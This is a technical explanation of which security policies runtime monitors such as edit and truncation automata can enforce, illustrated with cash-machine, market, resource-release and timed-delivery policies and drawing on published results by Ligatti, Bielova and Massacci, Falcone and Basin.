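- *Only finitely many prefixes of σ are valid.* The automaton outputs the longest of them and holds back everything after it. The output is valid, but it differs from σ. Because P is a renewal property, σ is invalid, so transparency does not require the automaton to preserve it.

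Soundness relies on the part of the definition of a renewal property by which an infinite execution with infinitely many valid prefixes is valid. Transparency relies on the converse, that a valid infinite execution has infinitely many valid prefixes. The automaton only needs an algorithm that checks whether finite executions are valid.

The theorem does not limit how long the automaton may hold an action before releasing it. Suppose the nonempty valid prefixes of an infinite execution have lengths 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After releasing the hundredth action, the automaton holds the next 899 until the thousandth arrives, and then holds almost 9,000 before the following release. It eventually releases every action, so the enforcement is transparent, but no fixed buffer is large enough.

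### A cash machine

In the 2009 version of the paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker illustrated the theorem with a cash machine. The machine's software must log each amount before and after dispensing it. Here start(n) is the first log entry, dispense(n) pays out n dollars, and end(n) is the second log entry. A valid execution consists of any number of complete withdrawals, each of the form start(n); dispense(n); end(n), and may go on forever.

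The policy that a cash machine must carry out only complete withdrawals is not a safety property, because start(20) is invalid but can be extended to a complete withdrawal. It is not a liveness property either, because an execution that begins by dispensing cash remains invalid however it continues. It is a renewal property because an infinite execution is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes, which end where each withdrawal is completed.

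Suppose the software completes a withdrawal of 20 dollars, begins one of 50 dollars, and crashes before the final log entry.

| Target attempts | Held back | Monitor outputs |
|---|---|---|
| start(20) | start(20) | · |
| dispense(20) | start(20); dispense(20) | · |
| end(20) | Nothing | start(20); dispense(20); end(20) |
| start(50) | start(50) | · |
| dispense(50) | start(50); dispense(50) | · |
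| Nothing more | start(50); dispense(50) | · |

The machine pays out 20 dollars, and both log entries are written. The second customer gets no cash, and the log doesn't record the attempt. Without the monitor, the second customer would have received 50 dollars and the log would lack the final entry. A truncation automaton can't prevent this, because the software might crash after the automaton has let the cash out but before the payment is logged.

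Ligatti, Bauer and Walker implemented the policy in Polymer, their language and system for writing monitors for Java programs. The monitor lets the software continue as if it had dispensed the cash, but the cash comes out only after the software tries to write the final log entry. This works only if the software doesn't need a real response from the dispenser in between.

Many systems, like the cash machine, work in transactions. Ligatti and colleagues describe every policy whose valid executions are sequences of complete transactions as a renewal property. This is true if no complete transaction is the beginning of a longer one, but can be false otherwise. Suppose a transaction is a deposit followed by any finite number of receipts. If the target makes one deposit and then prints receipts forever, the execution so far is a complete transaction at every step after the deposit. But the infinite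 execution is not a sequence of complete transactions, because its only transaction never ends.

In another of their examples, a user may obtain credentials any number of times and then log in, and may repeat this process indefinitely, but must never log in as the root user, who has full control of the system. An execution that ends with the user obtaining credentials is invalid, but logging in can make it valid, so the rule is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because no continuation can make an execution valid after a root login. If the system has no root login, the rule becomes a liveness property, since a login then makes any finite execution valid. The rule is a renewal property in both systems.

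### When only one continuation is left

Edit automata can also enforce a few properties that are not renewal properties. Suppose a beacon has a single action, blink, and must either stay off or blink forever. The only valid executions are the empty execution, ·, and the infinite execution blink; blink; blink; … This is not a renewal property because the infinite execution's only valid finite prefix is ·.

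An edit automaton can enforce the policy by ceasing to read its input when the target first attempts to blink, then inserting blinks forever. If the target was going to blink forever, the output equals the input. If it was going to stop after five blinks, the automaton has turned an invalid execution into a valid one. An insertion automaton uses the same method when pay can only be followed by serve.

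To describe exactly what edit automata can enforce up to equality, Ligatti and colleagues widened the renewal condition to allow for this case. The property must still be reasonable, and an infinite execution σ must be valid exactly when at least one of the following is true:

1. infinitely many prefixes of σ are valid; or
2. σ is valid and has a finite prefix σ′ with no other valid continuation, and the monitor can compute from σ′ that σ exists and what its actions are.

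An edit automaton can do no more than this. Suppose an edit automaton M enforces P up to equality. If infinitely many prefixes of σ are valid, M must output each of them in full, because the target might stop after any of them. M's output on σ is then σ itself, so σ is valid by soundness.

Now suppose that σ is valid but has only finitely many valid prefixes. M must output all of σ. If M kept reading input while doing so, its output would have to be valid before each read, because the target might stop there. As the output grew, infinitely many prefixes of σ would have to be valid, which contradicts the assumption. M must therefore stop reading after some finite prefix σ′ and output the rest of σ whatever the target does. Since M outputs every valid execution unchanged, σ must be the only valid continuation of σ′.

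Ligatti and colleagues thought this case added relatively little to the power of edit automata and only sketched the proof. The case no longer applies when the target has more than one possible next action. If the beacon can blink red or green in any order, the automaton cannot predict which colour would have come next, so no edit automaton can enforce the policy up to equality.

### Sorting policies

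The following table classifies several policies. "Eventually audit" allows the empty execution and every execution that contains an audit. "Log out repeatedly" requires every action other than a logout to be followed eventually by a logout, so a nonempty finite execution must end with a logout and an infinite one must contain infinitely many logouts. "Release every resource" requires the target to close each resource at some point after opening it, and the table covers the case where there are at least two resources.

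| Policy | Safety | Liveness | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open a private file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log out repeatedly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cash-machine policy | No | No | Yes |
| Terminate | No | Yes | No |
| Never terminate | No | Yes | No |
| Release every resource | No | Yes | No |
| Terminate and never open a private file | No | No | No |

"Terminate" fails the half of the definition that soundness needs, because an infinite execution violates the policy even though all its finite prefixes are valid. Adding a ban on opening private files doesn't help, because an infinite execution that never opens one still violates the policy despite having only valid prefixes. The combined policy is also no longer a liveness property, since a finite execution that opens a private file can't be extended into a valid one.

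"Never terminate" fails the half of the renewal condition that transparency requires, since an infinite execution is valid but none of its finite prefixes are. The policy also forbids the empty execution, which is what a monitor outputs if the target does nothing.

Liveness is therefore a poor guide to what a monitor can enforce. Edit automata can enforce some of the liveness properties in the table but not others, and the cash-machine policy is enforceable though it is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

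### Releasing two resources

"Release every resource" is the most practical of the policies that edit automata cannot enforce. Ligatti and colleagues call it general availability, because a resource that one program never releases is unavailable to the others. Suppose the target uses two resources in overlapping turns.

| Target attempts | Open afterwards |
|---|---|
| open₁ | 1 |
| open₂ | 1 and 2 |
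| close₁ | 2 |
| open₁ | 1 and 2 |
| close₂ | 1 |
| open₂ | 1 and 2 |

The target then repeats the last four actions forever. It always closes a resource within three actions of opening it, so the infinite execution is valid. But at least one resource is open at every moment after the start, so the only valid finite prefix is the empty one.

An edit automaton that waits for a valid prefix holds back every action forever, so a target that complies with the policy accomplishes nothing. No other edit automaton does better, because the execution meets neither condition of the exact theorem. It has only one valid prefix, and at every point the target has many valid ways to continue.

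This difficulty does not arise with a single resource. If the target always closes the resource after opening it, the resource is closed at infinitely many points in the execution, and the execution up to each of those points is valid. If the target leaves the resource open forever, the resource is closed at only finitely many points.

The policy for two resources is the conjunction of two single-resource policies. Each of these is a renewal property but their conjunction is not, so a conjunction of renewal properties need not be a renewal property. Halting monitors can enforce a conjunction by watching the same target, but edit automata can interfere with each other, for example when the target's actions go through a monitor for resource 1 and that monitor's output goes through a monitor for resource 2.

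| Target attempts | Monitor for resource 1 releases | Monitor for resource 2 releases |
|---|---|---|
| open₁ | · | · |
| open₂ | · | · |
| close₁ | open₁; open₂; close₁ | open₁ |
| open₁ | · | · |
| close₂ | · | · |
| open₂ | · | · |
| close₁ | open₁; close₂; open₂; close₁ | open₂; close₁; open₁; close₂ |

If the target stops here, the combined output is open₁; open₂; close₁; open₁; close₂, which leaves resource 1 open. The monitor for resource 1 released the missing close₁, but the monitor for resource 2 is still holding it.

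The two-resource policy is enforceable under a more permissive standard than equality. Suppose the order of actions on different resources doesn't matter, so two executions are equivalent if they contain the same actions on each resource in the same order. A monitor can then hold the actions on each resource separately and release open₁; close₁ as soon as close₁ arrives, whatever the state of resource 2. Both resources are closed after every release, and the monitor eventually outputs every action of a valid execution. Ligatti and colleagues found it difficult to describe in general what edit automata can enforce up to equivalence, and their theorem mostly restates how the automaton works.

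It makes matters worse to count every finite execution as valid on the grounds that a target that stops early might still have closed its resources. An infinite execution that opens a resource and never closes it is still invalid, but all its finite prefixes are now valid, so the policy fails for the same reason as "terminate", even with a single resource. A fixed deadline avoids the problem, because "release within ten steps" is a safety property under this lenient reading.

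### The safety-progress classification

In *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) tried to determine, without first choosing a kind of monitor, which properties are enforceable. They used the *safety-progress classification*, which Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli developed for infinite executions. It classifies properties by how many prefixes of an infinite execution must pass a test ψ, which is defined on finite executions.

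| Class | Prefixes that must pass ψ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | Never open a private file |
| Guarantee | At least one | Perform an audit at some point |
| Response | Infinitely many | Log out infinitely often |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | From some point on, only read |

Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the *obligation* properties, such as "either never open a private file or perform an audit at some point". Combining response and persistence properties in the same way gives the *reactivity* properties, which include everything that linear temporal logic can express. These classes are nested, unlike safety and liveness, which overlap only in the trivial property. For example, every obligation property is both a response and a persistence property.

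Falcone and colleagues extended the classes from infinite to finite executions, using the same test ψ for both. Under a response property, a finite execution is valid if it passes ψ and has arbitrarily long continuations that also pass.

One definition of enforcement requires a monitor to leave valid executions unchanged and to cut each invalid execution down to its longest valid prefix. An invalid infinite execution with infinitely many valid prefixes has no longest valid prefix, so a property is enforceable under this definition if every invalid infinite execution has only finitely many valid prefixes.

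Some persistence properties are not renewal properties. Suppose a policy requires that from some point on the target only reads, and a finite execution is valid if it ends with a read. A target that keeps alternating between reading and writing forever violates this policy, but its execution is valid after every read. A monitor that holds back actions until they complete a valid prefix releases each write at the next read, and so outputs the whole invalid execution.

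Falcone and colleagues also showed how to build a monitor from a finite automaton for the policy. The monitor's response depends on the input so far and its possible continuations.

| Input so far | Continuations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All valid | Release everything and switch off |
| Valid | Some invalid | Release everything |
| Invalid | Some valid | Hold the action |
| Invalid | All invalid | Halt the target |

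For the cash machine, this monitor halts the software if it is about to dispense cash before logging the amount. The edit automaton described earlier would instead keep storing actions it could never release. Under "eventually audit", the monitor switches off after the audit, so it adds no overhead for the rest of the run.

Unlike Ligatti and colleagues, Falcone and colleagues did not require the empty execution to be valid. If no prefix of the input is valid, their monitor outputs nothing, even when the policy forbids the empty execution. They suggest labelling such an output as incorrect. Under this approach, "eventually log out" is enforceable, although no monitor can be sound for it in the usual sense.

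Their main conclusion is that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties. This doesn't follow from their definitions, because the criterion includes only the half of the renewal condition that soundness needs. The two-resource policy meets the criterion because any infinite execution that violates the policy leaves some resource open from some point on, and so has only finitely many valid prefixes.

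But the two-resource policy is not a response property as Falcone and colleagues define the term for finite and infinite executions together. Under a response property, a valid infinite execution has infinitely many prefixes that pass ψ. Each of these prefixes is a valid finite execution, because the later ones are arbitrarily long continuations of it that also pass ψ. Conversely, every valid finite execution passes ψ, so an infinite execution with infinitely many valid prefixes is itself valid. Every response property in this sense is therefore a renewal property, which the two-resource policy is not. The discrepancy seems to come from their proof, which uses automata that can have several acceptance conditions, such as one for each resource, whereas their definition has only one test.

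Their definition of what a monitor must do covers only finite inputs, so it misses the problem. On the overlapping sequence of opens and closes, their monitor holds back every action. This is correct at each step because the longest valid prefix is always empty. But the infinite execution is valid, and the monitor never outputs any of it.

If we consider only infinite executions, the two-resource policy does belong to the response class. To construct ψ, we wait until resource 1 is closed, then until resource 2 is closed, and then start again. A finite execution satisfies ψ if it ends just as we complete a round. We complete infinitely many rounds exactly when neither resource stays open forever, which is what the policy requires of an infinite execution.

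In the overlapping sequence, the first round ends after open₁; open₂; close₁; open₁; close₂. The third action closes resource 1 and the fifth closes resource 2, but the fourth reopens resource 1. This prefix passes ψ but is invalid as a complete execution. A monitor that released its actions at this point would leave resource 1 open if the target then stopped. For a renewal property, ψ must accept exactly the finite executions that the policy accepts, because the target may stop after any action.

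## What the monitor does with executions that break the policy

When the target complies with the policy, soundness and transparency require the monitor's output to equal the input or be equivalent to it, which leaves the monitor almost no freedom. If the target breaks the policy, the output only has to be valid and need not resemble what the target attempted.

*A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) gives the example of a program that must close every file it opens but leaves the last one open. A monitor could add the missing close, or delete the last open and the reads and writes that follow it. It could also delete the actions on files that the program closed correctly, or add actions unrelated to the program. All of these edits count as enforcement if the resulting execution is valid.

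People install monitors because they expect some executions to break the policy, so the gap affects the very cases that monitors are for.

### The market automaton

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (2008), Bielova and Massacci came across the problem by accident. As an exercise, they tried and failed to prove that the main example in Ligatti and colleagues' paper on edit automata enforces its policy, using that paper's theorem on effective enforcement.

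The example is a market where customers can take n apples, written take(n), and pay for n apples, written pay(n). A customer who takes n apples must pay for n apples. The customer may pay before or after taking them, and the paper treats the two orders as equivalent. Customers can also do other things, such as browse.

Ligatti and colleagues drew an edit automaton for this policy. When a customer takes apples, the automaton holds the action back. If the customer's next action is the matching payment, the automaton outputs take(n); pay(n). For any other action, it cancels the sale and outputs warn. When a customer pays first, the automaton holds the payment, lets any browsing through, and outputs the whole sale once the customer takes the apples.

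The theorem's proof constructs a different automaton for the same policy. This automaton holds actions back until the whole input so far is valid.

The paper describes the market only in English, so comparing the two first required a precise policy. Bielova and Massacci wrote out fifteen sequences of actions and the output they thought the description required for each. The table shows four of these sequences, of which only the first is valid.

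| Target attempts | Expected output | Drawn automaton | Constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1); take(1) | pay(1); take(1) | take(1); pay(1) | pay(1); take(1) |
| take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; take(2); pay(2) | · |
| take(1); pay(2); take(2) | pay(2); take(2) | warn | · |
| pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; warn | · |

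In the second row, a customer takes an apple without paying, browses, and then buys two apples properly. The drawn automaton issues a warning and lets the sale go through. The constructed automaton never outputs anything, because no continuation can make an execution valid once it contains an unpaid apple. If a thousand customers use the market in one execution and the first doesn't pay, the other 999 can't buy anything.

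The theorem is correct that *some* edit automaton enforces the policy, and the constructed one does. But it doesn't provide a way to check whether an automaton that someone has already drawn enforces the policy, and it doesn't imply that two automata enforcing the same policy will handle a bad execution the same way.

The drawn automaton reverses the valid execution in the first row, so it is transparent only if the two orders count as equivalent. Bielova and Massacci nevertheless classify it as enforcing the policy up to equality. It is sound only if the policy permits warn, which is not one of the target's own actions. Its output also differs from the expected output on all three invalid inputs. In the third row, it treats take(1); pay(2) as one failed sale and discards both actions, so the customer's two apples are not paid for. Discarding only take(1) would have preserved the second sale.

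Even the expected outputs involve some guesswork. The English description calls for a warning when a customer takes apples without paying immediately, but the expected output in the third row doesn't include one. Bielova and Massacci listed the fourth input as unclear because the description doesn't specify whether a customer may make a second payment before collecting the apples from the first.

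Permanent silence can be reasonable when a program has tried to send out a private file, because the program may be malicious and a security team might prefer that nothing it does afterwards has any effect. In a market with many customers, the same response would block everyone because of one person's mistake. Soundness and transparency allow the monitor either to stay silent or to resume output, so the choice requires another criterion.

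### Monitors that only delay

To explain the difference, Bielova and Massacci divided edit automata into finer classes.

A *late automaton* can delay the target's actions but not otherwise change them. Whenever it reads an action a, it splits what it was holding, followed by a, into a part that it outputs now and a part that it keeps:

held; a = released; kept

A late automaton's total output is always a prefix of the input, but the automaton need not be sound, meaning that its output can still violate the policy. For example, a late automaton that outputs the first action as soon as it reads the second turns take(1); browse into take(1), in which an apple is taken but not paid for.

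An *all-or-nothing automaton* is a late automaton that, at each step, releases either everything it holds, including the current action, or nothing. It can also be unsound, because it may release everything at the wrong moment.

A *Ligatti automaton* for a property P is an all-or-nothing automaton that releases its actions exactly when the input so far satisfies P. The theorem constructs this automaton. On a bad execution, it outputs the longest valid prefix and discards the rest, a remedy that Bielova and Massacci call "amputation". Given take(1); pay(1); take(2); browse, it outputs the completed first sale and nothing else.

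The drawn automaton belongs to none of these classes, since warn is not part of the input.

When a finite execution is invalid, a late automaton that is sound and transparent up to equality must amputate it, outputting only its longest valid prefix τ, as a Ligatti automaton does. The target might have stopped after τ, so by then the automaton must have output all of τ. Any further output would make the total a longer prefix of the input, and every longer prefix is invalid.

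Bielova and Massacci thought that something lay between the two. They defined *late precise enforcement*, which requires a monitor to be sound and transparent and only to delay actions, and gave an example that they believed met this definition without being a Ligatti automaton. Their monitor holds back the complete sale take(1); pay(1) until the customer does something else. But if the customer leaves after paying, the sale never goes through, even though the execution was valid, so the monitor is not transparent. By the argument above, no other monitor can meet the definition without being a Ligatti automaton.

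To correct an execution more gently, the monitor must do more than delay actions and either drop an action while keeping later ones, change the order, or insert a new action.

Bielova and Massacci also made the constructed automaton more practical. In the theorem's proof, each state records everything the target has attempted, so there are infinitely many states. Their version, like Falcone and colleagues' monitor, starts from a finite automaton for the policy and keeps the held actions in a queue. The policy's author doesn't have to design the monitor by hand, but the monitor still outputs only the longest valid prefix of an execution that breaks the policy.

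Talhi and co-authors showed how to recover a policy from an edit automaton that enforces it. Bielova and Massacci pointed out that the method assumes the monitor inserts only actions it suppressed earlier, so it works for Ligatti automata but not for the drawn market automaton. They left the general case open.

### Removing the bad iteration

Bielova and Massacci (2012), in *Iterative enforcement by suppression*, proposed a monitor for policies whose valid executions consist of repeated iterations, such as sales in a market or withdrawals from a cash machine. The monitor removes invalid iterations and keeps the rest.

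In the market, an iteration could be either a complete sale or a single browse. Given take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2), the monitor drops take(1) and outputs the rest. The customer doesn't get the unpaid apple, but the later sale goes through. The monitor still has to hold take(1) until the next action arrives, since that action might be the payment.

This output matches the expected one except that it lacks a warning, which a monitor can't add if it only removes iterations. For the other two invalid inputs in the table, dropping the unmatched take(1) or pay(1) gives exactly the expected output.

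The aim was to make enforcement more predictable when the target breaks the policy. Elsewhere, the same two researchers compare predictability to continuity in calculus, where a small change in a function's input causes only a small change in its output. One way to apply this idea to executions is to let d(σ, τ) be the number of actions that we must insert or delete to turn σ into τ. We can then require a bound b(k) for each number k such that, for every valid τ and every σ,

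d(σ, τ) ≤ k ⇒ d(M(σ), τ) ≤ b(k)

The bound may depend on the number of mistakes but not on the length of the execution. Suppose τ consists of a thousand sales of the form take(1); pay(1), and the target omits the first payment. The input is one insertion away from τ. The Ligatti automaton outputs nothing, which is 2,000 insertions away from τ, and this distance grows with the length of the execution. A monitor that removes the bad sale outputs the other 999, which is two insertions away from τ however many sales follow.

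The policy's author still has to decide where an iteration begins and ends. In take(1); pay(2); take(2), the bad iteration could be take(1) alone or take(1); pay(2). If it is take(1), the customer gets two apples. If it is take(1); pay(2), the remaining take(2) has no payment, and the customer gets none. The drawn automaton behaves as if the bad iteration were take(1); pay(2).

Removal also works best when iterations are independent. If the bad iteration creates an account that later ones use, removing that iteration may leave a sequence that complies with the policy but uses an account that was never created.

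### Comparing possible corrections

Khoury and Tawbi (2011), in *Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies*, proposed a more general restriction, under which the output must be valid and must also preserve the essential parts of what the target attempted. The policy's author specifies what is essential by ordering the executions. If σ ⊑ τ means that τ preserves everything essential in σ, the requirement is

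∀σ: P(M(σ)) and σ ⊑ M(σ)

Unlike transparency, this restricts the output for every σ, whether valid or not.

Taleb and colleagues suggest that the ordering for the file policy could depend on how many files the program opens and then closes. A monitor could then no longer delete the correct parts of an otherwise bad execution. For the market, we can likewise count completed sales and let σ ⊑ τ if τ contains at least as many as σ. A sale is complete if the customer takes the apples and makes the matching payment immediately afterward, or pays first and takes the apples before any other payment or taking.

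Each of the four inputs in the table contains one completed sale. The constructed automaton keeps it only in the first row, where the input is valid. The drawn automaton keeps it only in the first two rows. The expected outputs keep it in all four, as does removing the bad iteration.

This ordering excludes the worst responses but permits some strange ones. A monitor could replace a sale of two apples with a sale of one, or insert sales that nobody asked for. It could also delete all browsing, even from a valid execution, unless we keep transparency as a separate requirement.

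In *Equivalence-preserving corrective enforcement of security properties* (2015), Khoury and Tawbi use an equivalence relation instead of an ordering, and require the output to be equivalent to the input even when the input is invalid. Under transparency, equivalent executions must be either all valid or all invalid. That condition cannot hold here, because an invalid execution would then have only invalid equivalents, and no monitor could correct it.

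In the market, we could treat two executions as equivalent if they contain the same completed sales in the same order. The monitor may then drop an unpaid apple, but it may not remove or add a sale, or change its size. This equivalence suits the market better than the ordering does, although the monitor can still delete all browsing.

The ordering and the equivalence relation both set a minimum standard, and several corrections may meet it. For example, suppose a program may not send anything after reading a secret file unless it first records the transmission in a log. If it reads the file and attempts to send without a log entry, the monitor could halt it, insert the entry, or suppress either the read or the send. To choose among such corrections, Taleb and colleagues divide enforcement into three stages:

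1. Generate every execution that the monitor could produce by making permitted changes to the input.
2. Discard those that violate the policy.
3. Rank the rest and output the best one.

The policy's author can specify the permitted changes, the policy and the ranking separately, without having to build an automaton that combines them. Drábik and co-authors had earlier assigned a cost to each action of the monitor and looked for the correction with the lowest cost. Taleb and colleagues consider fixed costs too restrictive, because the value of a correction can depend on its context.

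In the market example, the result depends heavily on these choices. Suppose the target attempts `take(1); browse`, and the monitor may drop or insert any action, including a warning. The valid candidates include `browse`, `warn; browse` and `take(1); pay(1); browse`. Of these three, the last ranks highest by number of completed sales, because it contains one and the others contain none. But the monitor would then enforce the policy by charging a customer who never agreed to pay. If we forbid it to insert payments or whole sales, every remaining candidate contains zero sales, so we can't use the ranking to choose between them. We would need another criterion, such as warning the customer or changing as few actions as possible.

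### Recovering after a violation

A monitor can also limit the damage from a bad execution by returning to normal as soon as it can. The Ligatti automaton never recovers from an unpaid apple because it keeps testing the sequence of actions that the target attempted, which still contains that apple. But the policy applies to the monitor's output, which omits the apple. A monitor that instead tests its own output followed by the next actions can treat later customers normally.

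*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) turns this into a requirement called *eventual transparency*. Once the target reaches a point from which all its possible behavior complies with what remains of the policy, the monitor must not alter that behavior, even if it intervened earlier. Eventual transparency implies ordinary transparency, because a target that complies from the start is already at such a point. In the market, the monitor may drop the first customer's unpaid apple, but if everyone afterwards is certain to pay, it must let their sales through. The requirement doesn't specify how the monitor should correct the original violation, and it doesn't limit interventions on a target that might still break the policy again.

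For safety properties, a stricter rule applies at every step. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which covers systems that combine discrete events with continuous time, requires the monitor to forward an event unchanged whenever adding it to the output so far gives a safe output. The monitor doesn't have to predict whether the target will comply later. Shields follow similar rules to keep their corrections small.

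The original market policy is not a safety property, because a customer who takes an apple before paying can make the execution valid by paying next. Suppose instead that customers must pay in advance, so that take(n) is allowed only after a matching payment that the customer has not yet used. This policy is a safety property, and it almost determines the monitor's behavior. Given take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2), a monitor that can suppress actions drops take(1) and must forward the rest immediately.

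A monitor that intervenes only when necessary at each step doesn't always minimise the total number of changes. Suppose the policy is "no Send after FileRead" and the target attempts FileRead; Send; Send; Send. The monitor must forward FileRead, since reading a file is allowed, and then suppress all three Sends. Suppressing FileRead alone would have been enough, but the monitor had to handle it before it could observe any attempt to send.

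## Actions the monitor cannot prevent, delay or fake

The results so far assume that the monitor can refuse any action the target attempts. Those for edit automata also assume that the target continues while the monitor holds an action back. Real monitors often have less control. For example, a monitor cannot stop a clock, and it cannot hold back a program's request for input to see what the program does next, because the program does nothing more until it receives the input.

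Schneider's rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than some maximum is a safety property whether the maximum is measured in execution steps or in seconds. A monitor can enforce a limit in steps by halting the target before it takes the step that would break the limit. It can't enforce a limit in seconds this way, because the user keeps waiting after the target halts. If we represent time by an action *tick* that occurs once per second, the action that breaks this limit is a tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

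### Actions the monitor can only observe

In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues extended Schneider's theory to such actions in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the target, and *only-observable* ones, which it can't. We write O for the set of only-observable actions.

Ticks and many administrative actions belong to O. For example, a file server's monitor may observe that an administrator has given a user a new role. The monitor can't undo this, but it can take the new role into account when the user next asks for a file.

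The definition also depends on the *trace universe* U, the set of possible executions, which contains every prefix of each of its members. For policies about time, U consists of the infinite executions with infinitely many ticks, together with their finite prefixes, because time never stops.

A property P is *enforceable* for a given U and O if there is an algorithm that accepts or rejects finite executions and meets four conditions:

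1. It accepts the empty execution.
2. If it accepts an execution and all its prefixes, it gives an answer for every possible next action.
3. If that next action is in O, the answer is to accept.
4. A possible execution satisfies P exactly when the algorithm accepts all its finite prefixes.

The monitor runs this algorithm before each action and terminates the target at the first rejection. The third condition ensures that the algorithm never rejects an action that the monitor can't prevent. The fourth combines soundness and transparency.

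Basin and colleagues illustrate the definition with two policies for a system whose actions are tick, fail, login, request and deliver. Only tick and fail are in O. It makes sense to put fail there, because a monitor that could prevent failures would not need a policy about what happens after them.

The first policy forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. When the monitor observes a failure, it blocks every login until four ticks have passed. Three ticks would be too few, because the first may come immediately after the failure. The monitor never has to block a tick or a failure, so the policy is enforceable.

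The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops in the meantime. Suppose a request arrives and the system does nothing.

| Execution so far | Valid | Can the monitor prevent the last action? |
|---|---|---|
| request | Yes | Yes |
| request; tick; tick; tick | Yes | No |
| request; tick; tick; tick; tick | No | No |

The algorithm must accept the execution with three ticks because it is valid, and it must then accept the fourth tick because ticks are in O. The resulting execution is invalid, so no algorithm meets all four conditions, and the policy is not enforceable. The monitor could avoid every violation by blocking all requests, but it would also block those that the system would have answered in time.

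### A stricter kind of safety

Both policies are safety properties in the ordinary sense. To separate them, Basin and colleagues added a condition on where the violation happens. P is a safety property *relative to U and O* if

∀σ ∈ U : ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ finite σ′ ≼ σ : σ′ does not end in an action from O, and ∀τ ∈ U with σ′ ≼ τ : ¬P(τ)

Every violation of the login policy happens at a login, which is controllable. A violation of the delivery policy happens at a tick. The system could still have complied by delivering just before that tick, so every earlier prefix could still be extended to a compliant trace.

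Basin and colleagues proved that this kind of safety is almost all that enforcement requires. If an algorithm can decide which finite executions are possible, P is enforceable if and only if

1. P is a safety property relative to U and O;
2. an algorithm can decide whether a finite execution is a prefix of some valid execution in U; and
3. P allows the empty execution.

If every action is controllable and every execution is possible, these are the three conditions for truncation automata.

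For one direction of the proof, suppose that P is enforceable and that σ is a possible but invalid execution. The algorithm rejects some finite prefix of σ. Let σ′ be the shortest such prefix. Its last action can't be in O, because the algorithm would then have had to accept σ′. No continuation of σ′ is valid, because the algorithm accepts every finite prefix of a valid execution. P is therefore a safety property relative to U and O.

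For the other direction, let the algorithm accept exactly the finite prefixes of valid executions in U. We mainly need to check that it never rejects an action from O. Suppose that σ has a valid continuation in U, that a is in O, and that σ; a is possible but invalid. By the first condition, some prefix of σ; a does not end in an action from O and has no valid continuation. Since σ; a ends in an action from O, that prefix must be a prefix of σ. But then the valid continuation of σ also continues that prefix, which is a contradiction. So σ; a is valid, and the algorithm accepts it.

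A policy can become unenforceable when a single action moves into O, the set of actions the monitor can observe but not control. Suppose that after every failure, the system must undo everything it has done, in reverse order, before it continues. If the monitor can prevent failures, it can enforce this policy. If it can't, a second failure may occur while the system is still undoing its work after the first, which the policy forbids. The policy's author could fix this by specifying what the system should do when a failure interrupts the undoing.

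### How hard it is to check a policy

Someone writing a policy wants to know in advance whether a monitor can enforce it. This is easy to check for the delivery policy if we describe it with a deterministic finite automaton that counts the ticks since the request. After three ticks, the automaton reaches a state from which one more tick leads to rejection. Since the monitor can't prevent a tick, the policy is not enforceable.

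The general problem is harder, and Basin and colleagues determined its complexity for several ways of describing a policy.

| Description of the policy | Deciding whether it is enforceable |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton | Undecidable |

A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the description, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, even the memory can grow exponentially. Time limits have this effect because a formula can express a large number in few digits, so a limit of a million seconds takes only seven digits to write but stands for a million ticks.

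A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with an unlimited stack, which it needs for policies such as undoing actions in reverse order. Whether a policy given by such an automaton is enforceable is undecidable, even if the monitor can prevent every action. The proof starts with any pushdown automaton and adds the empty execution and all infinite executions to the set it accepts. Every finite execution then has a valid continuation, so the enlarged policy is not a safety property if any finite execution is invalid. The enlarged policy is therefore enforceable only if the original automaton accepts every nonempty finite execution, and no algorithm can decide that for every pushdown automaton.

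When a policy in one of the first three forms is enforceable, the monitor can be built from the automata used in the check. It tracks the states the automaton could be in and discards those from which no valid execution remains. If a controllable action would leave no states, the monitor terminates the target before the action happens.

### Delaying some actions while others go through

Basin and colleagues considered only monitors that terminate the target. Uncontrollable actions cause additional problems for monitors that hold actions back.

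A market policy might require every sale to be complete, with `pay` followed by `serve`, but allow a `tick` at any time. The execution `pay; tick; serve` is then valid. A monitor that holds `pay` until `serve` arrives can't also hold `tick`, so it outputs `tick; pay; serve`. Because this differs from the input, the monitor isn't transparent up to equality, even though the change doesn't matter to the customer. A more suitable requirement is that controllable actions come out in their original order and uncontrollable ones appear immediately.

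Even that requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose the market can close at any moment and no payment is allowed after it closes, but the seller may still provide a service the customer has already paid for. The execution pay; close; serve is then valid. If the monitor holds pay, it cannot release it after the market closes, but if it releases pay immediately, the seller may stop and leave the sale incomplete.

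Before releasing an action, the monitor has to consider which uncontrollable actions might follow. Time limits make this harder, because each delay uses up some of the available time. In their tool GREP, Renard, Rollet and Falcone treat the problem as a game in which the monitor chooses when to release actions and an opponent chooses which uncontrollable actions occur and when. In some games, the monitor can guarantee a valid output only from a later point on, for example after the market has opened.

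### Emails and other actions with outside effects

An edit automaton lets the target continue as if its held-back actions had taken effect. In the 2009 version of their paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker pointed out that this is impossible for an action such as sending an email, if the policy depends on what the program does with the reply. The monitor would have to pretend to send the email and see how the program uses the reply before deciding whether to actually send the email, but nobody can reply until it has been sent. They also noted that a monitor may be unable to insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a required secret key.

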